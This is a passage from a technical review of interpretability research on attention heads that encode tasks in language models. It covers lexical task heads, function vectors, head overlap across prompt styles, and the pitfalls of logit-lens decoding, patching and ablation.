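A head with a high recognition score moves the residual stream toward the possible labels as a group. A head with a high learning score turns it toward the correct label within that group.

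They tested the distinction on Llama3-8B by removing the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 31 heads, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of predictions that were one of the possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model usually still gave a label, but more often the wrong one.

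Steering gave a matching result. Adding the sum of the recognition heads' outputs on prompts with examples to prompts without any raised accuracy to about the level that examples give. The learning heads' outputs helped less. The order reversed when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels to recognize.

To test whether the method depends on the exact words, they also used "positive" and "negative" to find heads on one sentiment dataset, then removed those heads while the model worked with "favourable" and "unfavourable". In five of six models, this did more damage than removing the heads found by adding up direct contributions. This is consistent with the idea that related words share a subspace.

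Recognition in this sense means identifying which answers are possible, which is roughly what "cities" would convey about capitals. Two tasks with the same labels have the same subspace, so the recognition score alone can't distinguish them. Copying is also possible again, this time from the examples. An example-based prompt for capitals contains no label like "city", but it contains many city names, like "London" and "Seoul". Yang, Cho and Inoue found that their recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which copy tokens that followed similar points earlier in the prompt.

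The score has two further weaknesses as a detector of domains. It ignores sign, so a head that pushes all the labels down scores as high as one that pushes them up. Its chance level also rises with the number of labels. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector keeps about 2% of its length when projected onto the subspace of two labels, but about 22% with 200 labels, roughly the number needed for a full list of capitals. A researcher who uses the score for capitals should therefore compare the result with the score for 200 other names, such as people or companies, and check the sign of the direct contributions.

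## Testing whether heads are shared across ways of asking

The word-list rule gives one set of heads when a task is posed as an instruction and another when it is posed through examples. Yang and colleagues compare the two sets for each of their 17 tasks. They then move the heads' outputs from one prompt to another to test whether a head's output after an instruction can have the same effect as its output after examples.

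### Counting the heads that appear under both styles

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets overlap by 73% on average. Only prompts the model answered correctly count toward either set. The study uses 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but the overlap results cover six.

The rule uses the same short word list for both styles, so every shared head has written at least one word from that list under each. This partly explains why the shared heads' wording is similar across styles. The rule doesn't guarantee any overlap, though, since a head that writes "city" after an instruction need not write it after examples. The examples contain no "city" to copy, so a large overlap limits how much of the instruction result copying can explain.

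The paper gives no formula for the 73%, and this limit could be tight or loose depending on which heads the percentage is taken over. If 60 heads passed for instructions, 20 for examples, and 15 for both, the shared heads would be 75% of the example set, but only 25% of the instruction set and 23% of all the heads in either. If Yang and colleagues divided by the smaller set, there could be dozens of heads that only copy.

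The 10% threshold also makes "shared" a loose term. A head that writes a listed word on 95% of instruction-based prompts and 12% of example-based prompts counts as shared, although it rarely writes the label when the model has to infer the task. A head with rates of 11% and 9% counts as unshared, although the two rates hardly differ. Plotting one rate against the other for every head would help. It would also be useful to split the instruction-based prompts in half and measure the overlap between the halves. If that overlap were 80%, then 73% would be close to the highest value one could expect.

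### How much overlap to expect anyway

The overlap also needs a lower limit for comparison. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a study of how models represent concepts such as "antonym" in different prompt formats, use a simple chance test when they compare two sets of heads. They treat the sets as independent random draws from all the heads in the model. If the sets contain $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the model's $N$ heads, the expected number in common is

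$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{N} = \frac{60 \times 20}{1{,}024} \approx 1.2$$

for the invented sets above. Fifteen shared heads would be far beyond this.

But heads aren't interchangeable, and many may never write a readable word on any task. If only 150 of the 1,024 heads ever did, two random sets drawn from those 150 would share eight heads on average, and an overlap of fifteen would be much less surprising.

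Other tasks provide a better baseline. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap in heads between every task posed as an instruction and every task posed through examples. They found that unrelated tasks often use different heads, while similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, share a significant portion. However, they give an average only for matching tasks and show the rest as shades in a grid. Interpreting the 73% requires the overlap between different but similar tasks, such as capitals posed as an instruction and currencies posed through examples. If that overlap were 60%, most of the 73% would reflect heads that work on any question about a country.

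Different tasks use some of the same heads, such as head 25 of layer 16, so a monitor couldn't identify a task just from which heads are active and would have to examine what those heads output.

### Moving a task into a bare prompt

The prompt "Japan:" names a country but no task. To supply the task, Yang and colleagues take each lexical task head and average its output at the last position over many prompts for capitals. They multiply the average $\bar{a}_h$ by a scaling factor $s$ and use the result in place of whatever the head writes on the bare prompt:

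$$a_h \leftarrow s\,\bar{a}_h$$

If the model now answers "Tokyo", the averages, which cover many countries, must have supplied something about what to do with Japan.

Yang and colleagues kept the heads and the bare prompts the same and changed only the source of the averages, which was either one of several wordings of the instruction or prompts with examples. The different sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, but the gain varied by task, from about 10% of task performance to as much as 90%. They ran the experiment both with heads selected on instructions and with heads selected on examples.

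As a control, they patched the same heads with averages from a related task. For capitals, the related task used prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is". These averages didn't have the same effect, so the improvement doesn't come just from putting a large vector where the lexical task heads write.

This is better evidence than the overlap because it doesn't depend on which words a head decodes to. No selection rule guarantees that an average taken from examples will work as well as one taken from instructions. However, currencies and capitals are different types of answer, so averages from prompts about a country's largest city would be a stricter control.

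The transfer also doesn't show that the two averages are the same vector. Yang and colleagues infer from the patching that a head's activations are more similar across styles than across tasks, but vectors can have similar effects without being similar. Opiełka and colleagues give an example using function vectors built from examples in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same concept, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

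Yet patching worked between these formats, at least in one direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching the most effective head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. In the other direction, the most effective head raised it by only 2 points. To claim that lexical task heads write the same thing for instructions and examples, a researcher would have to compare the vectors themselves and find that a head's averages for the two styles are closer to each other than to its averages for other tasks.

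The scaling factor raises a different problem, because a large enough $s$ can give a head an influence that it never has when the model runs normally. Patching shows that these outputs can be enough to supply a missing task. Testing whether the model needs them when the prompt already states the task would require ablation, and Yang and colleagues report none. The experiment would replace the outputs of the shared heads with their averages over many different tasks, then measure accuracy on ordinary prompts of both styles. The control would remove the same number of other heads from the same layers. If accuracy fell sharply for both instructions and examples, and much less in the control, the heads would be shared in a stronger sense than the present evidence supports. Yang and colleagues conclude from the range of 10% to 90% that lexical task representations are only part of how the model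 represents a task.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Yang and colleagues attribute some wrong answers to lexical task heads that are too weakly active. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes names the film instead of Dodge. In their view, the signal for "name the company" was too weak to overcome the association between the car and the film.

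Several of their results fit this account. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads than prompts that led to wrong ones, and the heads' outputs were longer on average. Adding more examples to a prompt also increased both the number of active heads and the length of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the length of the outputs. This correlation is weak evidence by itself because each data point is a number of examples, so anything in the model that grows with the number of examples would also correlate with accuracy.

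They therefore also intervened on prompts that the model had got wrong. They replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled averages from prompts it had got right, which repaired some of the failures. Accuracy on the failed prompts starts at zero, so any disturbance can only raise it. Applying the same intervention to other heads, and counting how many correct answers it spoils, would help as controls. The scaling also matters. If the heads' outputs were merely too weak, restoring them to their usual strength on successful prompts ($s = 1$) should be enough. A repair that needs several times that strength may be overriding the cause of the error instead of removing it.

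In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues looked at the retrieval heads. As they turned up the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top tokens, and each contributed more to the answer's score. We would expect this if the task label steers retrieval, and it is causal evidence that the lexical task heads affect the retrieval heads, but it doesn't show how. If the patched vectors led the model to "Tokyo" in some other way, later heads could pick up "Tokyo" from the residual stream and look like retrieval heads steered by the task label.

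### Prompts that fit two tasks

Some failures seem to come from a competing task. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model outputs "America". The intended task is to name the producer, but the second pair could equally well illustrate naming the country, because the Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile.

Yang and colleagues compared the ambiguous prompts with controls that had the same queries and number of examples, but used unambiguous pairs such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer lexical task heads for producers, and activated them less strongly, while the heads for countries were more active. This fits the idea of two tasks competing. But unlike the controls, the ambiguous prompts also contain the name of a country, so a head that writes "country" whenever a country has just appeared would give the same result.

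A second experiment, in which the task is to pick the even number from a pair, avoids this difficulty. The control examples fit that rule but not the rule of picking the first number. In the ambiguous prompts, the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both rules. The model picked the even number 94% of the time after the control examples and 0% after the ambiguous ones.

The 0% that Yang and colleagues describe as a failure caused by ambiguity is more accurately a different choice of rule. A score of zero is possible only if the queries are lists like [1, 6], where the two rules give different answers. A model that always picked the first number would score exactly zero on such lists, even though its answers would be consistent with the ambiguous prompt.

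The experiment is more useful as a test of the heads than as an example of failure, because both rules take the same kind of input and give the same kind of answer. Heads that represent only the answer type should therefore activate equally for both. On prompts that call for the first number, some heads decode to "first", "starting" and "beginning". The ambiguous prompts activated more of these heads than the controls did, and fewer of the heads for even numbers, which matches what the model then did. "First" also describes its task about as well as a single word can, while the heads for the even-number rule decode to vague words.

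### Tasks with two steps, and code

To see whether the heads matter beyond one-word questions, Yang and colleagues tested them on three two-step tasks. The model had to name the capital of the country where a national park is, the capital of the country where a landmark is, or the chief executive of the company behind a product. They identified heads for each step separately, such as "country" heads and "capital city" heads, and patched scaled averages from correct prompts into prompts that had failed. This recovered between 12% and 50% of performance, depending on the task. The result suggests that labels for both steps contribute, but not that the model goes through the steps in order.

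They also tried to change the programming language in which the model writes, using 164 problems from HumanEval-X, a benchmark that poses the same coding problems in several languages. Here the lexical task heads are those that decode to "Python" or "JavaScript". Activating the Python heads at moderate strength while the model completed a JavaScript function led it to write Python 90% of the time. One of their examples shows what happened at different strengths:

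| Scaling factor | What the model wrote in a JavaScript function |
|---|---|
| 1 | A normal solution in JavaScript |
| 6 | JavaScript comments that contain the word "Python", then a solution in Python |
| 10 | "Python Python", over and over |

We would expect the heads' direct contribution to cause the collapse at the highest strength. Their outputs point toward the token "Python", so scaling them up enough makes that token the top prediction in any context.

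The example in the middle row may have a similar explanation. The model writes the word "Python" before the code, and any competent model would then tend to continue in Python, just as it would if a person had typed the word. When Yang and colleagues activated the JavaScript heads in a Python function, the model likewise wrote "JavaScript" in a comment before the code. So the switch might not require later layers to read a task label. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing the language's name and seeing whether it still changes language.

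### Function vectors from instructions and from examples

Davidson and colleagues, who found mostly different heads for function vectors, covered 50 tasks and 12 models from the Llama and OLMo families. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the lexical-task-head study, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

They select heads by their effect on the answer, and never decode them. For each task, they average a head's output over prompts that the model answers correctly. They then patch this average into a prompt that conveys nothing about the task, one head at a time and without scaling, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer:

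$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{answer} \mid a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - P(\text{answer})$$

Todd and colleagues had already provided an uninformative version of example prompts, which pairs the inputs with shuffled answers. The right form for an uninformative instruction is less obvious. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds: strings of tokens that the model finds about as probable as the real instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They averaged the results across the three because the top heads hardly differed. The 20 heads with the largest average effect across tasks supply the function vector.

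In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% when a function vector derived from instructions was added to a bare query. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in the two Llama-3.2-3B models, and only 4 in the two Llama-3.1-8B models.

Even 4 shared heads is well above chance by the test that Opiełka and colleagues use. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 0.4 heads on average, and fewer than one in 2,000 such pairs would share four or more. Davidson and colleagues' result therefore shows some sharing, though it is limited.

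They also tested how well each list serves the other style. These are the average effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points of probability:

| Heads | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Median of all heads | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

Heads from the wrong list have about a quarter of the effect of heads from the right one. Much of this effect probably comes from the four heads on both lists. If those four are typical of the top 20, the other 16 instruction heads raise the probability by only about 0.09 points with examples, and the other 16 example heads by about 0.07 points with instructions. Both effects are still well above the median head's.

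Davidson and colleagues attach more importance to the difference between 0.37 and 0.19. They also built function vectors from the top heads for one prompt style and those heads' average outputs for the other. These mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones, but accuracy usually fell less when instruction heads were combined with outputs from examples than when example heads were combined with outputs from instructions. They conclude that models infer tasks from instructions partly with heads that play a minor role for examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. To check that not just any set of heads would work, they built vectors from the heads with the least effect and from those with the most harmful effect. With these vectors, accuracy stayed at the baseline or fell below it.

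Their evidence that function vectors from instructions and from examples carry different information is less secure. In three of their four main models, adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. But for some models and tests, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit must come from adding a larger vector rather than from a second source of information.

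### How both results can hold

Yang and colleagues checked whether their lexical task heads were simply function-vector heads under another name. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared them with the top 20 function-vector heads and found the two sets largely disjoint. The two studies therefore mostly describe different heads, and they also mean different things by "shared":

| Study | What counts as shared | Result |
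|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, overlap | A head writes a listed word on at least 10% of prompts in each style, for one task | 73% on average |
| Yang and colleagues, patching | Scaled averages from either style supply the task to a bare prompt | About 10% to 90% of performance |
| Davidson and colleagues | A head is in the top 20 for each style by its effect on the answer, averaged over tasks | 4 or 7 heads out of 20 |
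| Opiełka and colleagues | Function vectors for one concept point the same way in different formats | Nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts |

A model can easily satisfy some of these conditions and not others. For example, one group of heads might label the task in the same words however the user poses it, while another group might contain different heads depending on the style of prompt. The published summaries are compatible with this. Davidson and colleagues describe "different, partly overlapping mechanisms", and Yang and colleagues, in a summary for lay readers, describe "some shared underlying components". The title of the lexical-task-head study makes a stronger claim than either summary.

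The search for function-vector heads tests every head in the model for its effect on the answer. If lexical task heads can recover up to 90% of performance on a task, why does the search mostly miss them?

One reason could be that the search averages over tasks. Suppose that a head raises the probability of the right answer by 10 points on capitals and does nothing on 49 other tasks. Its average effect is 0.2 points, far below the 1.47 points of a typical top-20 head for examples, so the search would miss it. The search also patches one head at a time, whereas Yang and colleagues patch the whole set together. Ten heads that each write "city" might have a large effect only when patched together.

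The less favorable explanation is that lexical task heads have small effects at their normal strength and large effects only when scaled up. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could repeat the search separately for each task and report the effect of the full set of lexical task heads at a scaling factor of 1.

Opiełka and colleagues provide a precedent for heads that represent a task consistently without driving the answer. They looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts illustrate the same concept, whatever the format. This selects for sharing directly, without a word list. The heads they found are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but most are different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two rankings share one head in the top 20, 12 in the top 50 and 28 in the top 100. Chance would give about 2 in the top 50 and 10 in the top 100, so how separate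 the two groups look depends on the cutoff. The finding that lexical task heads are disjoint from the top 20 function-vector heads may also depend on the cutoff.

The sums of these heads' outputs, called concept vectors, behave differently from function vectors. In one experiment, a prompt mixed examples of antonyms and of translation into French, then gave the word "salty". Concept vectors for "antonym" made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to answer "sweet", whether they came from English, French or multiple-choice prompts. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts begin with one. But concept vectors had almost no effect on a prompt without examples, so they could strengthen a task already in the prompt but not introduce one.

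Lexical task heads can introduce a task when suitably scaled, so they are probably not just the same heads found in another way. Neither paper compares the two sets. The comparison would be easy, since both papers use Llama 3.1 8B, although one uses the base model and the other mainly the instruction-tuned version. That difference may not matter much, because Yang and colleagues found that the base model's lexical task heads, though fewer for most tasks, largely coincide with the tuned model's and have comparable effects. Function vectors from instructions, however, work much better in instruction-tuned models.

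Even a head that passes every test for being shared may write different outputs after instructions and after examples. In the few heads common to both of their lists, Davidson and colleagues found that average outputs for short and long instructions resembled each other more than either resembled the outputs for examples, though the gap narrowed in later layers. The same measurement on the lexical task heads would show whether a head that decodes to "cities" after both an instruction and a list of examples writes the same vector in both cases.

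## Checking that the decoded words affect the answer

Even if a head wrote the same vector after an instruction and after examples, that vector might not affect the answer. Later layers might not use it, its direct contribution to the answer might be too small to change it, or a later layer might cancel the vector.

Cancellation is easy to see in the toy model, leaving normalization aside. The head writes (1, 0.1, 0), which decodes to "city". Suppose that a component in a later layer writes (−0.9, 0, 0). Together they add (0.1, 0.1, 0) to the stream, and the leading token changes from "city" to "Tokyo":

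| Token | Head alone | Head plus later component |
|---|---|---|
| city | **2.00** | 0.20 |
| cities | 1.83 | 0.21 |
| Tokyo | 1.20 | **0.30** |
| the | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| company | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The head hasn't changed, so the logit lens still decodes its output as "city". Its direct contribution to "city" is also still 2.00, because the later component's −1.80 counts separately.

The effect of removing the head depends on why the later component writes (−0.9, 0, 0). If it writes this in response to the head, it stops when the head is removed, and "city" falls by only 0.20. If it writes this on every prompt, "city" falls by the full 2.00, to −1.80. The table would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

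A word that is later cancelled may still have been useful. A retrieval head in a layer between the two components could use "city" to find "Tokyo" before the later component removes it. If models work as Yang and colleagues propose, removing "city" would even help, since it is the wrong answer to the prompt.

### Heads whose output later layers erase

Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure in 2021. Two years later, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a clear case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in the stream $a$ at a later point:

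$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the whole output is present and 0 if none of it is. For the toy model's two vectors, it falls from 1 to 0.11. For head 2 of layer 0 in GELU-4L, it stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer together cancelled about 91% of the output by writing in the opposite direction. When Janiak and colleagues removed the output from those six heads' input, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to it.

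They then wrote four prompts on which this head seemed to help. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom" and the head's direct contribution favors "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, the contribution hardly changed. The head favors "bottom" whatever its input, and later heads remove most of the effect. The same swap greatly changed the contributions of four other heads.

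This is one head in one small model, and they chose the prompts to suit it, but their advice applies more widely. They recommend varying the prompts so that the right answer differs, and combining direct contributions with activation patching. Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama already passes a version of the first test, since it writes "companies" rather than "cities" when the task changes.

Later work suggests that partial erasure is common in Llama 3.1 8B, the model where Yang and colleagues found that head. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighboring layers in this model tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They found the pattern in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It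 is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include layers 13 and 16.

The next layer's opposition depends on what it receives. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, reversing some directions almost completely but strengthening others. Feed-forward networks produce most of this opposition, and they also oppose the attention heads just before them.

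The model may reverse the "Cities" direction or strengthen it. The study measured whole layers, so its results don't show which, but the projection ratio for head 25 would be easy to compute. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that each layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. If they are right, some decoded words are candidates that the next layer removes.

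### Words that the model promotes and then suppresses

Some heads mainly lower the scores of words that earlier layers have raised. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

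An analysis of the head's weights shows that for about 85% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten tokens whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs of them in the Pythia models.

Copy suppression requires the word to be in the prompt. The instruction "The capital city of Japan is" contains "city", but the prompt with the London and Seoul examples doesn't. If Llama has copy-suppression heads, they could make "city" less likely after the instruction but not after the examples. The decodings at layer 16 would still match, even though the decoded word would affect the output differently.

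A similar process occurs when a model lists several answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. After "1. Beijing 2.", the model has to name another Chinese city. Both models first raise the scores of all three answers in the list, including Beijing. From about layer 28 of 32, they lower the scores of the answers already given.

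To find the source of the suppression, Yan and Jia used a method they call Token Lens, which adds up what all the heads in a layer take from chosen positions and then decodes the sum. In late layers, attention to "Beijing" lowers the score of "Beijing". They also blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers and looked at how the feed-forward networks' outputs changed. Normally, these networks use the earlier answers to suppress repeats and promote new answers.

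Someone who decoded only the layers before 28 might conclude that the model was about to repeat itself. Similarly, on a prompt with examples of capitals, "London" and "Seoul" might score highly in the middle layers and drop out later. One decoding also can't establish a head's role, because Yan and Jia found that the heads that more often promoted the relevant words also more often suppressed them. They used one prompt template for each model and dataset and analyzed only cases where all three answers were correct, so the pattern may differ when a model makes mistakes.

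### Components that make up for a missing head

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing a component to test whether it matters usually lowers the right answer's logit by less than the component's direct contribution. We would expect the drop to be at least that large, and probably larger, since later layers also lose whatever they read from the component.

Researchers ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the model's top answer. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the top answer's score somewhat, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses restored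 about 70% of the lost score.

Researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, teaches models to compensate in this way. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define self-repair as

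$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{final score} - \Delta\,\text{direct contribution of the head}$$

for the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the final score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

The final normalization does some of this repair, without any other component compensating for the deleted head. When we deleted the head from the toy model earlier, normalization alone offset about a third of the loss for "Tokyo". Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution in real models.

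Copy suppression explains another part of the repair. If a head stops promoting a word, the heads that suppress the word suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on sentences that it has to complete with the right name. When they removed three heads that write the name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads, which had been doing little, started to copy the name.

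All these measurements are of the answer's score. A domain label is supposed to work indirectly, by guiding retrieval, and McGrath and colleagues list whether models also replace missing features of this kind as an open question. Removing one head may also change very little, even if the label is essential, because several heads in Llama write "city" on the same prompt.

### Logit-Contribution Scoring

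*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses unusually thorough controls to support its interpretation of retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from a long context. In the main test, a long text contains one relevant sentence, such as one linking a character called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower. The model has to work out from the sentence's meaning that the answer is "Yuki". A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", so a method that only checks whether heads copy the words they attend to would miss it.

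The score starts from the contribution of each source position $j$ to the score of the correct answer token $y$. In the notation used earlier for splitting up a head's output, this is

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot c_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y \cdot W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_j$$

Suppose that the relevant sentence $R$ takes up $n$ of the $N$ positions. The head's score is

$$S = \sum_{j \in R} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin R} \phi_j$$

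averaged over the answer tokens in all the trials that the model got right. The second term is what an average stretch of irrelevant text of the same length contributes. A head that raises "Yuki" equally from every position therefore scores zero, however much it raises it.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a relevant sentence of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The sentence contributes 4.7 to the score of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Twelve average tokens from the rest of the text would contribute 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. Without the subtraction, over 90% of the head's apparent support for "Yuki" would come from text unrelated to the question.

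Next, they disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's query vector with an average one, so that where the head looks no longer depends on what the model is trying to find. They tested the model on 800 new trials and measured how well its output overlapped with the correct answer. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Heads disabled | Overlap with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
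| Up to 50 random heads | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| Top 50 by the best existing method, based on attention and copying | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention to the relevant sentence, with the same contrast | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

With the same heads disabled, the model could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts, such as which country Paris is in, about as well as before. This suggests that the result of zero didn't just come from breaking the model.

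A more serious objection is that the method selects heads that raise the answer's score, so disabling them might lower that score mechanically, whatever the heads are for. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the heads with the most negative values of $S$. They report that these heads contribute just as much to the answer's score, but mostly from irrelevant positions. Disabling up to 50 of them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

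This is the study's most important control for anyone decoding heads into words, because it suggests that a head can write the right word strongly and still not be needed. If that can happen with the answer itself, then finding "cities" strongly in a head's output is poor evidence that the model uses the word.

The control is imperfect, though. A head that reads the relevant sentence and lowers the answer's score also gets a negative $S$, and we wouldn't expect ablating it to hurt the model's performance. The ablation may also have left some contributions in place, because it changes where a head attends but not how the head transforms what it reads. A head that was already picking up "Yuki" from all over the text could go on writing much the same thing. Measuring the contributions again after the ablation would show whether this happened.

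The scores are also less reliable for individual heads than for groups. On two models, Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time from a run with the relevant sentence into a run where they had removed or scrambled it. The ten heads with the largest effects included only 2 of the method's top 10 in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. The expected overlap by chance is about 0.1 heads, so the two methods agree somewhat. Gema and colleagues conclude that the top heads matter together, but that the list doesn't identify heads that are each important alone.

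Several of the top heads in Gemma-3-12B are in layer 0, where patching found nothing important. The data fit two explanations. Later layers could cancel these heads' large contributions, as they do for the head in GELU-4L, or other heads could provide the same information in parallel, so that changing one head makes little difference.

Gemma-3-27B is an exception to the main result. The overlap was 0.369 after disabling the 20 heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring, and 0.118 after disabling the 20 chosen by attention to the relevant sentence. Reading the heads through a tuned lens closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but the heads it ranked highest were worse choices. In this model, where a head attends seems to be a better guide to its importance than what it contributes to the answer.

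The method would be easy to adapt to domain labels. It would use the direction for "city" instead of the direction for the answer. The relevant positions would be those of the instruction or the examples, which would sit inside a longer, unrelated text. The controls would be heads that write "city" just as strongly, but from the unrelated text.

### What patching and ablation can get wrong

Since patching a head replaces its whole output, an obvious refinement is to patch only the part that decodes to "cities". For a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher measures how far the activation points along $v$ in each run, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and changes run B by the difference:

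$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch like this can succeed by activating a pathway the model wasn't using. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with values (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B. Later layers read only the second coordinate, so this difference between the runs has no effect on the output.

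If we patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to run B and produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run. The patch has used a difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs. The changed output therefore doesn't show that the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes the runs.

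This also happens in real models. On the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues used optimization to search for a direction that encodes where the names appear in the sentence, and found one in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem. A direction chosen in advance, such as the unembedding row for "cities", should also be safer than one an optimizer picks for its effect.

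It also helps to patch the whole activation. In the example, that turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. If patching along one direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, that suggests a dormant pathway. It doesn't prove one, because two parts of a real activation could cancel each other.

Ablation understates a head's role when other components compensate, and McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may be the more robust ones. Ablation can also harm or even improve the model's performance for reasons that have little to do with the head's normal role, because it puts the model into states that no prompt would produce. Setting a head's output to zero is especially risky. In one case that Rushing and Nanda examined, zeroing a head that favored the right token sometimes raised that token's score, purely because of normalization.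 They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization scale fixed.

Still, they think ablation is useful for finding important components despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error seldom hides them. Mistakes are more likely with borderline heads, and one of several heads that all write "city" could easily be borderline.

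### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheaper checks first:

1. Give the head input from unrelated text. If "cities" keeps roughly the same score, the head writes it whatever the task, and the word is not evidence of a task representation.
2. Track how much of the head's output remains after each later layer. If most of it disappears, the direct contribution overstates the word's effect on the final scores, although other heads may have read the word first.
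3. Disable all the heads that write the label together, and compare the damage with that from heads that write it equally strongly from irrelevant positions. If accuracy holds up, the model either doesn't need the label or compensates for its loss, and changes in later components can help tell which. If both groups do similar damage, the result says nothing specific about the task.
4. Patch only the part of the output that decodes to the label, then only the remainder. If just the remainder restores the answer, the decoded words are probably a by-product. If the decoded part works but the whole output doesn't, the patch may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

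## Looking for task information that does not decode

A head may carry information about the task even when its top ten tokens are fragments and unrelated words. Function vectors can make a model perform a task that the prompt never mentions, and some of them decode to nonsense.

### What function vectors decode to

In GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues did most of their work, the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of a set $\mathcal{A}$ of ten heads, the ones with the strongest causal effects across tasks:

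$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

The vectors for every task come from the same ten heads, so they differ only in what those heads write. Todd and colleagues added the vectors to the residual stream of bare prompts about a third of the way through the model, and average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%.

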